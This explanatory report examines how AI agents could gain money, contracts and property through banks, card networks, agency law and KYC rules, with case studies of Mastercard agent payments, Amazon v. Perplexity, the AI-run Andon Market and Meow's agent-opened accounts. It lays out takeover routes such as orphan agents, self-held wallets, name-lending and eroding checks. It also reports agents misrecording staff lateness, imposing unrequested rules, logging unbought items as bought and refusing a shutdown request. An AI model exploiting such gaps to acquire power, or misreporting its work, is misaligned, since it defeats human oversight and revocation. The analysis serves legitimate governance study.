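# The institutional steps an AI system would need to acquire real-world power

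## How software comes to control money, contracts and property

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. It cannot own or sign anything in its own name. An AI system would ordinarily gain control of money, companies, staff or public authority through the institutions that grant access to them: banks, card networks, cloud providers, company registries, licensing boards and governments. Each has its own checks on applicants, most of which date from when every applicant was a human or an organisation run by humans.

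One way for software to spend money is through a bank card. On 28 January, Mastercard (2026) announced that an AI agent had bought cinema tickets in Australia from Event Cinemas with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. The agent ran on Matilda, a language model from the Melbourne firm Maincode, and the company IPSI processed the payment. A second purchase, of accommodation in Thredbo, was made with a Westpac credit card. These details come from Mastercard, and *AI shopping arrives in Australia retailers revolt*, a report from the Australian Computer Society, relies on the same announcement. A Commonwealth Bank executive described the purchases as "early, controlled trials".

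The ticket purchase relied on a chain of delegation, a series of grants of authority that begins with an institution and ends with software able to act. The bank opened an account for a customer after an identity check (often called KYC, for "know your customer"). It gave the customer a card, which is a credential, something that proves a right to act. The customer then agreed to let the agent use the card. When the payment went through, the customer's bank, the cinema's bank and the cinema could all see that an agent had made it. The customer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who is legally responsible for what it does.

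At every link in this chain, an institution can refuse, limit or withdraw access. The bank can decline the payment or close the account, Mastercard can stop recognising the agent, and the cinema can turn it away. Real chains are often longer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a financial institution that gives a task to an agent, which relies on somebody else's model, a data provider, a wallet operator or another agent. Each of these depends on software or cloud services that third parties control. Gong concludes that permission at the outset is no longer enough, and that somebody has to know whether each step that matters stayed within what the principal allowed.

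Until recently, a human was involved in nearly every step. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, who wants to sell software online. Sam buys a domain name with a credit card and a code sent to his phone, opens a cloud account with his business details, and signs up for analytics and payments one web form at a time. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work for the payments start-up Fewsats, treat these steps as obstacles that better infrastructure should remove. The steps also serve as checks, though probably not all of them were intended that way. Schemes such as Mastercard's remove some of the friction, but authority still starts with the account holder.

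### Being able to act and being allowed to

An agent with the card number has the capability to pay, but its authority to pay depends on what the people and institutions involved in the payment have agreed to. A thief with a stolen card can pay without authority. A new company director who is still waiting for the bank password has the authority to pay but cannot yet do so.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. This definition fits software badly because it depends on a reasonable belief, and because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. Even so, people can give software unclear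 instructions, just as they can with human agents. Someone who tells software to "book something nice for Saturday" has left most of the decision open. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), lawyers and computer scientists both recognise this problem of *under-specification*. Computer scientists have given much less thought to the third parties who have to deal with the agent.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, a browser whose agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, compared products and placed orders on the customers' instructions. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had objected in several cease-and-desist notices. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court reasoned that once a website prohibits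 AI agents from entering user accounts, continued access may break the law even if the user has given permission.

That order never took effect, because the appeal courts kept it on hold, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) vacated it. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, explain that the judges read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, as concerned with access by a person. The agent was "a tool, not a person", so the customer had accessed Amazon's servers. Perplexity's case was stronger because its instructions went through the customer's device rather than straight to Amazon. The court let its ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

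The Ninth Circuit's holding covers only "access" under the anti-hacking statute and on this record, and Perplexity might still be liable in tort (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide that Amazon had to let the agent in. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's post, points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. He also expects courts to look harder at how much a software provider does for its users, since a provider that does enough could itself become the legally relevant actor. For now, a customer's permission defeats an anti-hacking claim but does not override the shop's own conditions.

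Capability and authority do not always amount to power, which here means lasting control over resources that others recognise or cannot readily undo. A company's bank balance qualifies for as long as the bank, the suppliers and the courts treat the company as entitled to it. Two cinema tickets do not qualify, and neither does a stolen password that works only until somebody notices. Control can also last without recognition, because whoever holds the secret key to a self-held cryptocurrency wallet keeps control of the money even if everyone agrees that they have no right to it.

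### How the law treats software

A legal person is a human or organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States. As Hoppe (2026) explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, an AI system can therefore manage assets but not own them, and nobody can sue it when a transaction fails. Courts must attribute whatever it does to a human or a company.

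The American rules for contracts made by software go back to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that, according to the law firm Proskauer, every state but New York has adopted. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start an action or answer a message without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew the terms. The drafters anticipated the objection that a machine cannot intend to make a contract, and wrote in their official comment that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Under section 9, which deals with whose contract it is, an electronic record is a person's if it was that person's act. The drafters counted the acts of a person's software as the person's own, and gave the example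 of a computer that sends out a purchase order when stock reaches a certain level.

They based this on the view that software is a tool with "no independent volition of its own". But they added that, within the useful life of the statute, developments in AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The Ninth Circuit was applying a different statute in 2026, but its phrase about a tool suggests that judges are in no hurry to adopt such an interpretation.

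The federal counterpart, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter (E-SIGN), covers interstate and foreign commerce. It bars denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Australian law, which presumably governs the cinema tickets, is similar. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. It also cites a 2024 model law from the United Nations' trade law commission, which addresses how to attribute automated actions to the people who use the systems.

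In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 to a passenger who missed out on a bereavement discount because he relied on wrong advice from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

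These rules determine only who bears the consequences, and they do so incompletely. UETA's drafters called their approach minimalist and left ordinary contract law in place. A person who makes a mistake while ordering from a shop's electronic agent can sometimes get out of the contract if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake and the person promptly notifies the shop. If the software makes the mistake, its user mostly has to rely on the general law of mistake. All of these rules assume there is someone the contract can bind.

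### Three routes to control

Software can end up last in a chain of delegation in three ways, which differ in what the human at the start of the chain is doing.

Usually a human delegates willingly, as with the cinema tickets. Hoppe mentions businesses that are trying out systems to pay invoices, rebalance portfolios and negotiate terms. The law works here much as its drafters intended, because the same principal is liable and can stop the system. Control can still drift to the software through a series of grants, none of which need look like a transfer of power. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55 per cent of the AI uses that British financial firms reported involved some automated decision-making, though only a small share were fully autonomous. Gong expects agents to follow the same path into increasingly important work, still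 within limits.

A human may instead lend a name. The bank or registry then records that person as answerable, but the person does not direct what the software does and may not follow it at all. This looks identical to willing delegation in the records. The law may still find a defendant, because the records point to the name-lender, but there is no human who would notice trouble and step in. Institutions knew this problem long before AI from companies whose recorded owners were fronting for someone else, which is why many of them ask for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company regardless of whose names are on record. Delegation can also turn into name-lending gradually, and an owner who has not looked at an agent's transactions for six months is much of the way there.

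There may also be no human behind the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses the term "orphan" for an agent whose deployer has dissolved, died, become anonymous or never existed as a legal person. An agent can become an orphan without doing anything, if the firm that deployed it goes out of business and nobody switches it off. Such software could hold funds in a wallet it controls itself. A conventional bank would require an account application, identity checks and an allocation of liability, but Gong notes that software can already transact without a human-facing account in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on public blockchains). It might also act through a personhood substitute, a legal form such as a company that would let software direct property even though the law does not treat the software as a person.

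The attribution rules don't work for orphan software that has a wallet but no company, because there is nobody to whom E-SIGN's condition can apply. People who deal with the software have no one to sue, and if a supplier takes its money and delivers nothing, no person or company can sue on its behalf.

### Four questions about a chokepoint

How well a chokepoint holds, on any of these routes, depends on the answers to four questions.

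1. Does the check show that a person exists, that the person consents, or that the person controls what follows?
2. Does the institution make the check once or continually?
3. Can the applicant go to a laxer institution?
4. How fast can somebody withdraw access and recover losses?

A customer's existence is the easiest fact to establish, and who is in control is the hardest. An identity check can show that a customer is real, and a signature can show that the customer agreed to open an account, but neither shows whether the customer is delegating to the software or only lending it a name. Consent can also be specific or general. Mastercard announced that the cardholder had consented to the ticket purchase but did not make clear whether the cardholder approved those particular tickets or gave a standing permission. A bank would draw quite different conclusions about who was in control in each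 case.

When a check happens probably matters more for software than for people. A human who passes a check at sign-up tends to use the account at much the same pace a month later, while an agent's owner can replace the model overnight or run a hundred copies. Card payments handle this better than sign-up forms because the bank can approve or decline each payment. But continual checks help only as far as whoever runs them can keep up, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

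Strict rules at one institution achieve little if another offers the same access on easier terms. Card networks have an advantage here because one network's rules apply to many banks. Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, for example, both took part in the same Mastercard scheme. Self-held wallets are at the opposite extreme, because opening one doesn't require applying to any institution.

Withdrawing access that an institution has already granted (revocation) does not by itself recover the money. A bank can block a card quickly and can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can reverse a completed transfer out of a self-held wallet unless the recipient cooperates. Courts are slower than banks. Ten months after Amazon sued, it had won once and lost twice, and it still had no order in force to keep Perplexity's agent off its site. It could still try technical blocks or a contract claim.

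A *robust* check ties access to a person who controls what follows, repeats for as long as the access lasts, has no easier substitute elsewhere, and leaves time to cut off access before the losses are beyond recovery. Hardly any check does all of this, but strength on one count can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, a one-off identity check is less worrying if the bank can freeze the account the same day. A check is *eroding* if it gets worse on any of these four counts as agents come into use, even though the rule stays the same. Clicking "I agree" is a simple example. UETA's drafters treated the click as binding on a person who had been able to see the conditions first. When an agent clicks, the user is probably still bound, but the click is no longer much evidence that anyone read the terms.

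### Whether a capable AI would need permission

People who worry about AI systems gaining power disagree about how much these legal and institutional barriers matter. Some hold that a capable system would not need lawful access, because it could steal credentials, break into computers or persuade people to help it, and that it could move money even though the law does not treat software as an owner. On this view, checks at banks and registries hold back only the systems that would have followed the rules anyway.

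Others reply that an AI system could not sustain large operations by theft. A data centre needs electricity, spare parts and staff, which come from people and companies that expect payment and can stop supplying. The owner or the state can also take back whatever the system seizes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) offers some support, arguing that AI agents pursuing complex goals will seek to use the law as well as being subject to it. In its examples, a market-research agent signs a contract for data that is not public and might have to sue for a refund if the data never arrives, while an investment agent needs a contract to close its deal. These agents work for a start-up company, however, so the examples show that contracts and courts are useful to an agent doing ordinary business. They do not show that an agent could do nothing without them.

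Much of the disagreement is about how much an AI could control and for how long. Those who doubt that it needs lawful access already have a point about modest sums, since a self-held wallet needs nobody's approval. Lasting control of land, power stations or a payroll of thousands seems unlikely without cooperation, at least while humans still do the work and can refuse to. The harder cases lie between these, where a bank or supplier might cooperate without knowing that it was dealing with software, or might know and find the business profitable. The checks would then have failed even though the AI's power depended entirely on institutions' cooperation.

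## A San Francisco shop run by an AI agent

Andon Market sells books, candles, games and art prints in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened it on 1 April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge, according to Pirate Wires (2026). A shop deals mostly with private parties, and no regulator approves its orders one by one. Any refusal to deal with Luna would probably come from a landlord, a supplier, a tradesman or a job applicant.

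### What Andon Labs handed over

The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that they gave Luna internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000, and told it to set up a shop and run it profitably. Stan identifies the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but TechFeed, summarising an August article in The Decoder, names Claude Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs may have switched models.

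The launch announcement, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, adds a phone number, an email address and a view through the shop's security cameras. A post under Luna's name on the shop's website, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, also lists the bank account, purchasing and stock systems, sales data, the website, social media, and tools for hiring and scheduling. Luna is more than one program. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes each Andon Labs business as a lead agent with sub-agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics.

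Accounts differ on how closely humans supervise the shop. Andon Labs says that it monitors every interaction, and Petersson told Fortune's conference that its businesses have no human decision-makers. The post under Luna's name says that no human approved its orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand, and that Luna raises broken tools and strategic doubts with a "Board". But Moneywise, drawing on USA Today, reports that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases, and a reporter from SFGate, a San Francisco news site, wrote that humans had to rubber-stamp any decision.

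Luna most likely places small orders alone and needs approval for large ones, although Andon Labs has not published a threshold. The post is weak evidence by itself because a language model wrote it to answer sceptics on the forum Hacker News, and the model has no obvious source of information about which of its actions a human had looked at.

### Who acted and who was bound

Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, designed the brand and dealt with vendors. Its suppliers included a Los Angeles candle maker and a San Francisco ceramicist. It also arranged for local artists to leave work on consignment, so the shop pays them only when a piece sells.

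To get the shop built, Luna found painters on Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave instructions by phone and paid when the work was done. It found a contractor for the furniture and shelving in the same way. It then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to run the shop floor.

Humans did the things that needed a signature. "We did have to sign the lease," Petersson told USA Today. It is less certain who opened the bank account. The only source is an anonymous blog post, *From Failed Vending Machines to a Full Retail Store* (2026), which lists opening bank accounts among the tasks that needed a human. The same post says Luna drafted lease agreements and registered the business, but it also calls the store "entirely owned" by Luna, which cannot be right.

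No court has ruled on any of these transactions. The last column of the table shows how the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and employment law would ordinarily apply, assuming Andon Labs itself is the company behind the shop.

| Step | Who acted | Who was legally bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Andon Labs' founders signed | The tenant named in the lease, presumably Andon Labs, and the landlord |
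| Bank account | A human, on weak evidence; Luna then used it | The account holder and the bank |
| Stock orders | Luna; staff at Andon Labs approved significant ones | Andon Labs and the supplier |
| Art on consignment | Luna | Andon Labs and the artist |
| Painting and shelving | Luna hired; tradespeople did the work | Andon Labs and each tradesperson |
| Job adverts, interviews, selection | Luna | Andon Labs, which answers for how it recruits |
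| Employment | Andon Labs formally hired the people Luna chose | Andon Labs and the employee |
| Rotas and staff handbook | Luna | Andon Labs, as employer |
| Sales to customers | Luna at the till, staff on the floor | Andon Labs and the customer |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended; humans reviewed and carried it out | Andon Labs and the employee |

Luna's name appears nowhere in the last column. The shop's website calls Andon Market "San Francisco's first AI-owned retail store" and signs a motto "Luna, Owner", but this is advertising. A supplier who wanted to sue the owner over an unpaid invoice would first have to find out which company was behind the name.

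### What landlords, suppliers and applicants check

Private purchasing is a chokepoint because any seller can refuse to deal, but most sellers have little reason to investigate a buyer who pays first. A wholesaler that takes a card payment for a box of greeting cards wants the payment to clear. The bank has already identified the cardholder, and the wholesaler in effect relies on that identity check without seeing the result. It does not learn who decided to order the greeting cards and probably would not care.

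A wholesaler may also ask for a resale certificate. California retailers need a seller's permit, and they can buy stock for resale without paying sales tax by giving the supplier a certificate with their permit number. The certificate ties the order to a registered business, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program runs that business.

A supplier that ships goods today and gives the buyer 30 days to pay is lending money. To make sure there is somebody to sue if the bill isn't paid, it commonly asks for the buyer's legal name, a tax number and references from other suppliers, and it may want an owner's personal guarantee. Software can fill in the form, but a person or company has to be the debtor.

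The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the lease. Three years at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, which Luna's $100,000 budget would not have covered even if a landlord had been willing to sign with a program. A landlord also gives up possession of the shop, and removing a tenant who doesn't pay can take a court case. Landlords therefore look at a tenant's accounts, take a deposit and often restrict who may take over the lease.

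Small jobs can also involve credit, though people seldom think of them that way. The painters worked before Luna paid them, and the artists handed over pieces that might not sell for months. Neither group probably ran a credit check. According to Claw Times, one painter finished the job but complained of being put through an AI experiment and described the work as "painting a weird smiley face on a wall for a chatbot". The painters and artists were reasonably safe because a company with money backed Luna, but an email from software with no company behind it could have looked the same to them.

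Job applicants have more to lose than a painter does, since they may give up other work. They mostly need to know who will pay them. An American employer has to withhold income tax, pay payroll taxes and insure its workers against injury, all of which requires a legal person on record. At the shop, Andon Labs is openly that employer. It gives everyone who works there guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and its launch post promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

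The landlord, the wholesaler and the employee can each confirm that a company exists and can pay, but none of them checks who controls it. If one supplier is uneasy about selling to software, a competitor will usually make the sale. Refusal works as a check on credit and leases because every lender and landlord wants a solvent debtor, but it hardly works on small prepaid orders.

Andon Labs' own approval rule protects the company from its agent, but it does not help outsiders, who cannot see it. If Luna placed a large order without the required approval, a court would probably still treat the order as the company's under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Andon Labs could enforce the rule by cancelling the card and switching Luna off the same afternoon, but rent would still be due until about 2029.

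### Managing the staff

Luna's first serious failure as an employer came the day after the grand opening. It got the staffing schedule wrong and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in, according to Claw Times, citing Business Insider. Luna could see still images from a camera in the shop, and after one showed an employee on a phone during a slow hour, it added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt "dystopian".

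Luna then stopped using the handbook, which provided for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and for dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed's summary, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no action on the employee's contract.

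*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems with the same employee. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then forbade it, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day, the employee announced a second trip while alone in the shop, and Luna told the employee to "STOP".

Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its stored notes for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, people at the company reviewed the recommendation, and a human delivered the news. In its account, published on 14 August, Andon Labs wrote that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had ever fired a human employee before. Luna quickly recommended filling the vacancy with a candidate who had missed the first interview.

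"Fired by an AI" overstates Luna's role, since it needed a prompt to start the dismissal and a human to finish it. In the post under its name, Luna had answered "technically yes" when asked whether it could fire people. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, which suggests that the agent was too passive. He also worries about the opposite, and told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. One dismissal is too little evidence to tell which way later models will err, but it shows that Andon Labs kept the last step for itself, where a mistake would have exposed the company to a claim from the employee.

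The staff do not treat Luna as much of a boss. One told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which an assistant says it is almost as though he runs the store while an AI keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests to check the back room because he does not want to leave the shop floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

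So the agent had a manager's title and tools, but its instructions had effect only to the extent that the staff chose to follow them or Andon Labs chose to enforce them. The assistant still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. Perhaps a more demanding agent would have met more resistance or relied on its owners more often.

### Purchasing and money

Luna was a poor buyer. It kept ordering too many candles, as Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Techyes mentions that Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then tried to sell them. When software buys badly, its principal bears the loss, and suppliers have no incentive to prevent it because they still get paid.

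Selling was awkward too. The SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wanted a can of Olipop soda but was not allowed to buy it from the assistant at the counter. He had to pick up a phone and ask Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. After he corrected it, Luna put the sale through and he tapped his card.

By September, according to the same report, the original $100,000 was down to $60,000. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), citing TIME, had put the loss at nearly $40,000 in mid-August, which roughly agrees. These figures probably understate the shop's costs. Five months' rent is $37,500, and the SFGate reporter wrote that revenue lagged far behind the fees for running the AI model. If sales did not cover those fees, a $40,000 loss leaves almost nothing for wages and stock after rent, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills directly.

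A human shopkeeper with these results would soon have to ask the bank for help, but Luna can continue for as long as Andon Labs thinks the experiment is worth paying for. Andon Labs says it did not open the shop "for economic opportunity", and Barmann suspects that the shop exists mainly to market the company. The losses are some evidence of the agent's skill in 2026, but they don't show much about whether a business run by software would be cut off when it ran out of money, because this one has a backer with other reasons to keep it open.

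### From vending machines to other people's companies

Before opening the shop, Andon Labs ran vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to help with ordering and restocking. A later machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters talked its agent into giving away all its stock. Petersson nevertheless told Fortune in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent running the machine at Anthropic's office, and said that agents do best when the business is simple.

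Andon Labs has a more complicated business in Stockholm, a café run by an agent called Mona, which advertised for a barista, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's first week of ordering stock, when it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

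Petersson said Swedish labour inspectors had examined the café and passed it. Sweden's labour authorities are among the strictest in Europe, so the result has some significance, but Lichtenberg's report does not describe what they examined. Inspectors who look at contracts, hours and safety are checking the employer, so a company that meets its obligations can pass even if an agent writes the rotas. Similarly, a landlord can be satisfied with a tenant that lets a program choose its stock.

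Fortune's staff tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. About 25 editors and reporters tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead claiming that a request had official approval. It did worse at tracking dozens of orders at once. It recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

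Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. The employee was a customer with no authority over the agent, and an agent that any customer could switch off would be useless to its principal. The exchange did not test whether Andon Labs can stop Vendo without Vendo's agreement, which is what matters for revocation.

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its platform that other people can use to run their organisations. Pion gives agents email, phone, banking, a browser and secure computing, and is currently a research preview with a waiting list. At Andon Market, the same company signed the lease, employs the staff and reads the logs. With Pion, a customer could sign the contracts and be liable while Andon Labs supplied the agent and could cut it off, and either might assume that the other was watching the agent.

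Andon Labs' launch post for the shop said that as agents spread, humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" and guarantees like the ones it gives its own staff will become "intractable". A less careful owner would have to offer staff only what employment law requires, because nothing in the lease or supply contracts requires more. The landlord also wouldn't notice if the owner stopped reading the agent's logs.

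## A business bank account opened by an AI agent

The wholesalers that sold stock to Andon Market did not need to check who was buying, because a bank had already identified the cardholder. On 8 April 2026, according to the Miami Herald, a financial technology company called Meow announced a service that lets an AI agent handle the earlier step of applying for an account. A user pastes a two-sentence prompt into Claude, ChatGPT or a similar program, and the agent reads Meow's instructions and applies for a US business account. Once the account is open, the agent can issue cards and prepare payments.

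Meow, which is not a bank, steers applicants towards Grasshopper Bank and offers US companies Cross River Bank as an alternative. Under Cross River Bank's *Business Deposit Account Agreement*, the contract is between the bank and the depositor, and Meow performs services on the bank's behalf. Meow's *Terms of Service* (2026) limit the service to legal entities and exclude individual consumers and sole proprietors, so the customer is always a company or similar organisation rather than the agent.

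Meow's terms fit AI agents awkwardly. Anyone acting for a customer must be at least 18 and authorised to bind that customer. No language model can meet this condition, so Meow presumably treats whoever set up the agent as the one acting for the customer. Another clause forbids customers to use the service through any "agent" that Meow did not provide. The word is listed alongside spiders and crawlers, and the wording probably dates from when the concern was web scraping.

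### Who goes through the identity check

Meow's pages are inconsistent about how much an agent can do without a human. The launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), lists "complete KYC" among the things an agent can do, and a support page describes agents operating "independent of a human-managed account". But *Which business banking tools let an AI agent onboard itself* states that an agent cannot bypass human verification.

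The only first-hand account comes from an investor in the company. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the writer typed a single prompt into Claude Code and did nothing more until the agent reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off on.

Meow's documentation for developers, together with its instructions to agents, settles most of the matter.

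| Step | What the agent can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Request sign-up with an email address | Pass on the six-digit code that Meow emails |
| Forming a company, if there isn't one | Fill in the formation order | Pay for it and go through an identity check |
| Company details and documents | Enter and upload them | Supply the facts, and finish some extra forms on Meow's website |
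| Owners and signer | Add or remove them in the chat | Exist, and pass an identity check |
| Legal agreements | Fetch the link | Accept them, as the company's main representative |
| Review | Send the application and answer follow-up questions | Decide on it, as a compliance reviewer |
| Using the account | Nothing until a person signs in | Set a password and second factor, sign in and choose permissions |

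Meow approves an application only after every representative has passed the identity check. Meow's support article *How do I open a bank account using an AI agent* (2026) adds that an application from an agent goes through the same review as any other.

Representatives can follow a link and complete the identity check themselves, or a developer can submit their details through Meow's programming interface for Meow to check. In the second case, software completes the paperwork but Meow still checks a human, which is probably what the launch post was describing. The agent's job is close to that of an office assistant filling in forms for the boss. Accepting the agreements is the step that most clearly requires the human. The page for doing so opens without a login, and Meow tells customers to keep the link secret.

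### What the agent may do without asking

When an agent creates a bank transfer, wire or cryptocurrency payment, Meow by default stores it as a draft and sends it only after an authorized person approves it on Meow's dashboard. Meow enforces this on its own servers, so the rule applies whichever agent the customer uses. An agent can issue a virtual card directly, but Meow makes each card single-use and normally caps it at $1,000.

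The agent also needs a person to give it access to the account. The key it uses during sign-up lasts seven days and never provides that access. After approval, Meow requires someone to sign in through a browser and choose what the agent may do. It offers no unattended sign-in.

All this applies to agents that connect through Meow's command-line program or its MCP server (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools). Developers can also give a program an API key, which works like a long password, and have it send instructions directly to Meow. According to Meow's guide to moving money, an international payment sent this way waits for approval only if the customer's own security policy requires it, and otherwise goes into processing.

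*What Is an MCP Server for Business Banking* (2026), a Meow marketing page, described in May a "full autonomy" tier in which agents on the MCP server could make payments within set limits. Meow's developer documentation rules this out. Earlier versions of the command-line program used API keys and the current one does not, so Meow may have tightened its rules since May. Either way, a customer who relied on the marketing page could be wrong about whether anyone has to approve a payment.

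### What a US bank has to establish

Two federal rules govern the check at opening. The customer identification rule, 31 CFR 1020.220, requires a bank to obtain the customer's name, address and identification number before it opens an account, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. An American company's identification number is its tax number, and since June 2025 banks may get it from a third party instead of the customer. The bank must also verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It may finish within a reasonable time after the account opens, so Meow's practice of clearing every representative before opening an account is stricter than this rule.

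When a company opens an account, the company is the customer. The bank can verify its identity from documents such as articles of incorporation or a business licence, and has to look into the people with authority over the account only if those methods fail. The rule doesn't restrict who fills in the form, so Meow can let software do it without any change in the law.

Since May 2018, the beneficial-owner rule, 31 CFR 1010.230, has required banks to identify the individuals who own or control a company that opens an account. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company, which can be anywhere from zero to four people. Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive or managing member. The bank must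 identify this person even if no one meets the ownership test, and the person may also be an owner.

The bank must verify these people's identities, but it does not have to verify that they own or run the company. For that, it may rely on what the customer tells it unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the information. Under the rule, "the individual opening the account" provides this information and certifies it "to the best of the individual's knowledge", so the drafters evidently had a person in mind. Meow has the main representative accept "agreements, disclosures, and attestations" on a web page, which probably serves as the certification.

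Meow's application form follows the two tests closely. It accepts only ownership figures between 25 and 100 per cent for a beneficial owner. It requires exactly one primary representative, whose title must come from a list of eight ranging from chief executive officer to finance manager. That representative is the account's responsible person, the human whom the institution records as answerable.

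Meow also typically asks foreign companies for a shareholder registry and a register of directors, to prove who owns and runs the business. A US company initially has to upload only proof of incorporation, because Meow treats its tax number and its representatives' details as enough. Much of the bank's information about who owns a US company therefore comes from the applicant.

### A company with five equal owners

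Suppose five friends form a company to sell refurbished bicycles, and each takes 20 per cent. They ask an AI agent to open a bank account. The bank verifies the company from its incorporation document and tax number, then applies the ownership test, which none of the five meets. Four equal owners would each hold exactly 25 per cent, and the bank would have to identify all of them. It would also have to identify one of the five friends if she wholly owned a company that held another of the stakes, because her direct and indirect holdings would total 40 per cent.

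The control test still requires a named person, so the five friends choose one of themselves, Dana, who is the managing member. Dana passes the identity check and accepts the agreements, and the bank opens the account.

The bank now knows that the company and Dana exist. The applicant has told it that Dana runs the company, and it has no particular reason to doubt this. It may never have heard of the people who own the other 80 per cent, and it does not know whether they could outvote or replace her.

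Dana then connects an agent to the account. She might read each payment it drafts and reject some, approve every draft, a dozen at a time, or give the agent an API key so that it can make routine payments without her. The bank's record from the day the account was opened would be the same in all three cases.

The control test gives the bank someone to question and investigators somewhere to start. It does not identify who decides each payment, but that is not really a defect, because a rule requiring those names would be unworkable. The chief executive of a large company, for example, does not approve the stationery order. However, the test is weak evidence of who directs the account six months later, because the bank learned only what Dana's position was on one day.

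### Monitoring and closing the account

A bank's duties continue after it opens an account. Under 31 CFR 1020.210, it must understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, watch for suspicious transactions, and update customer information when the risk justifies it. Under 31 CFR 1020.320, it must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. These include payments that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, if the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank generally has 30 days to report after detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

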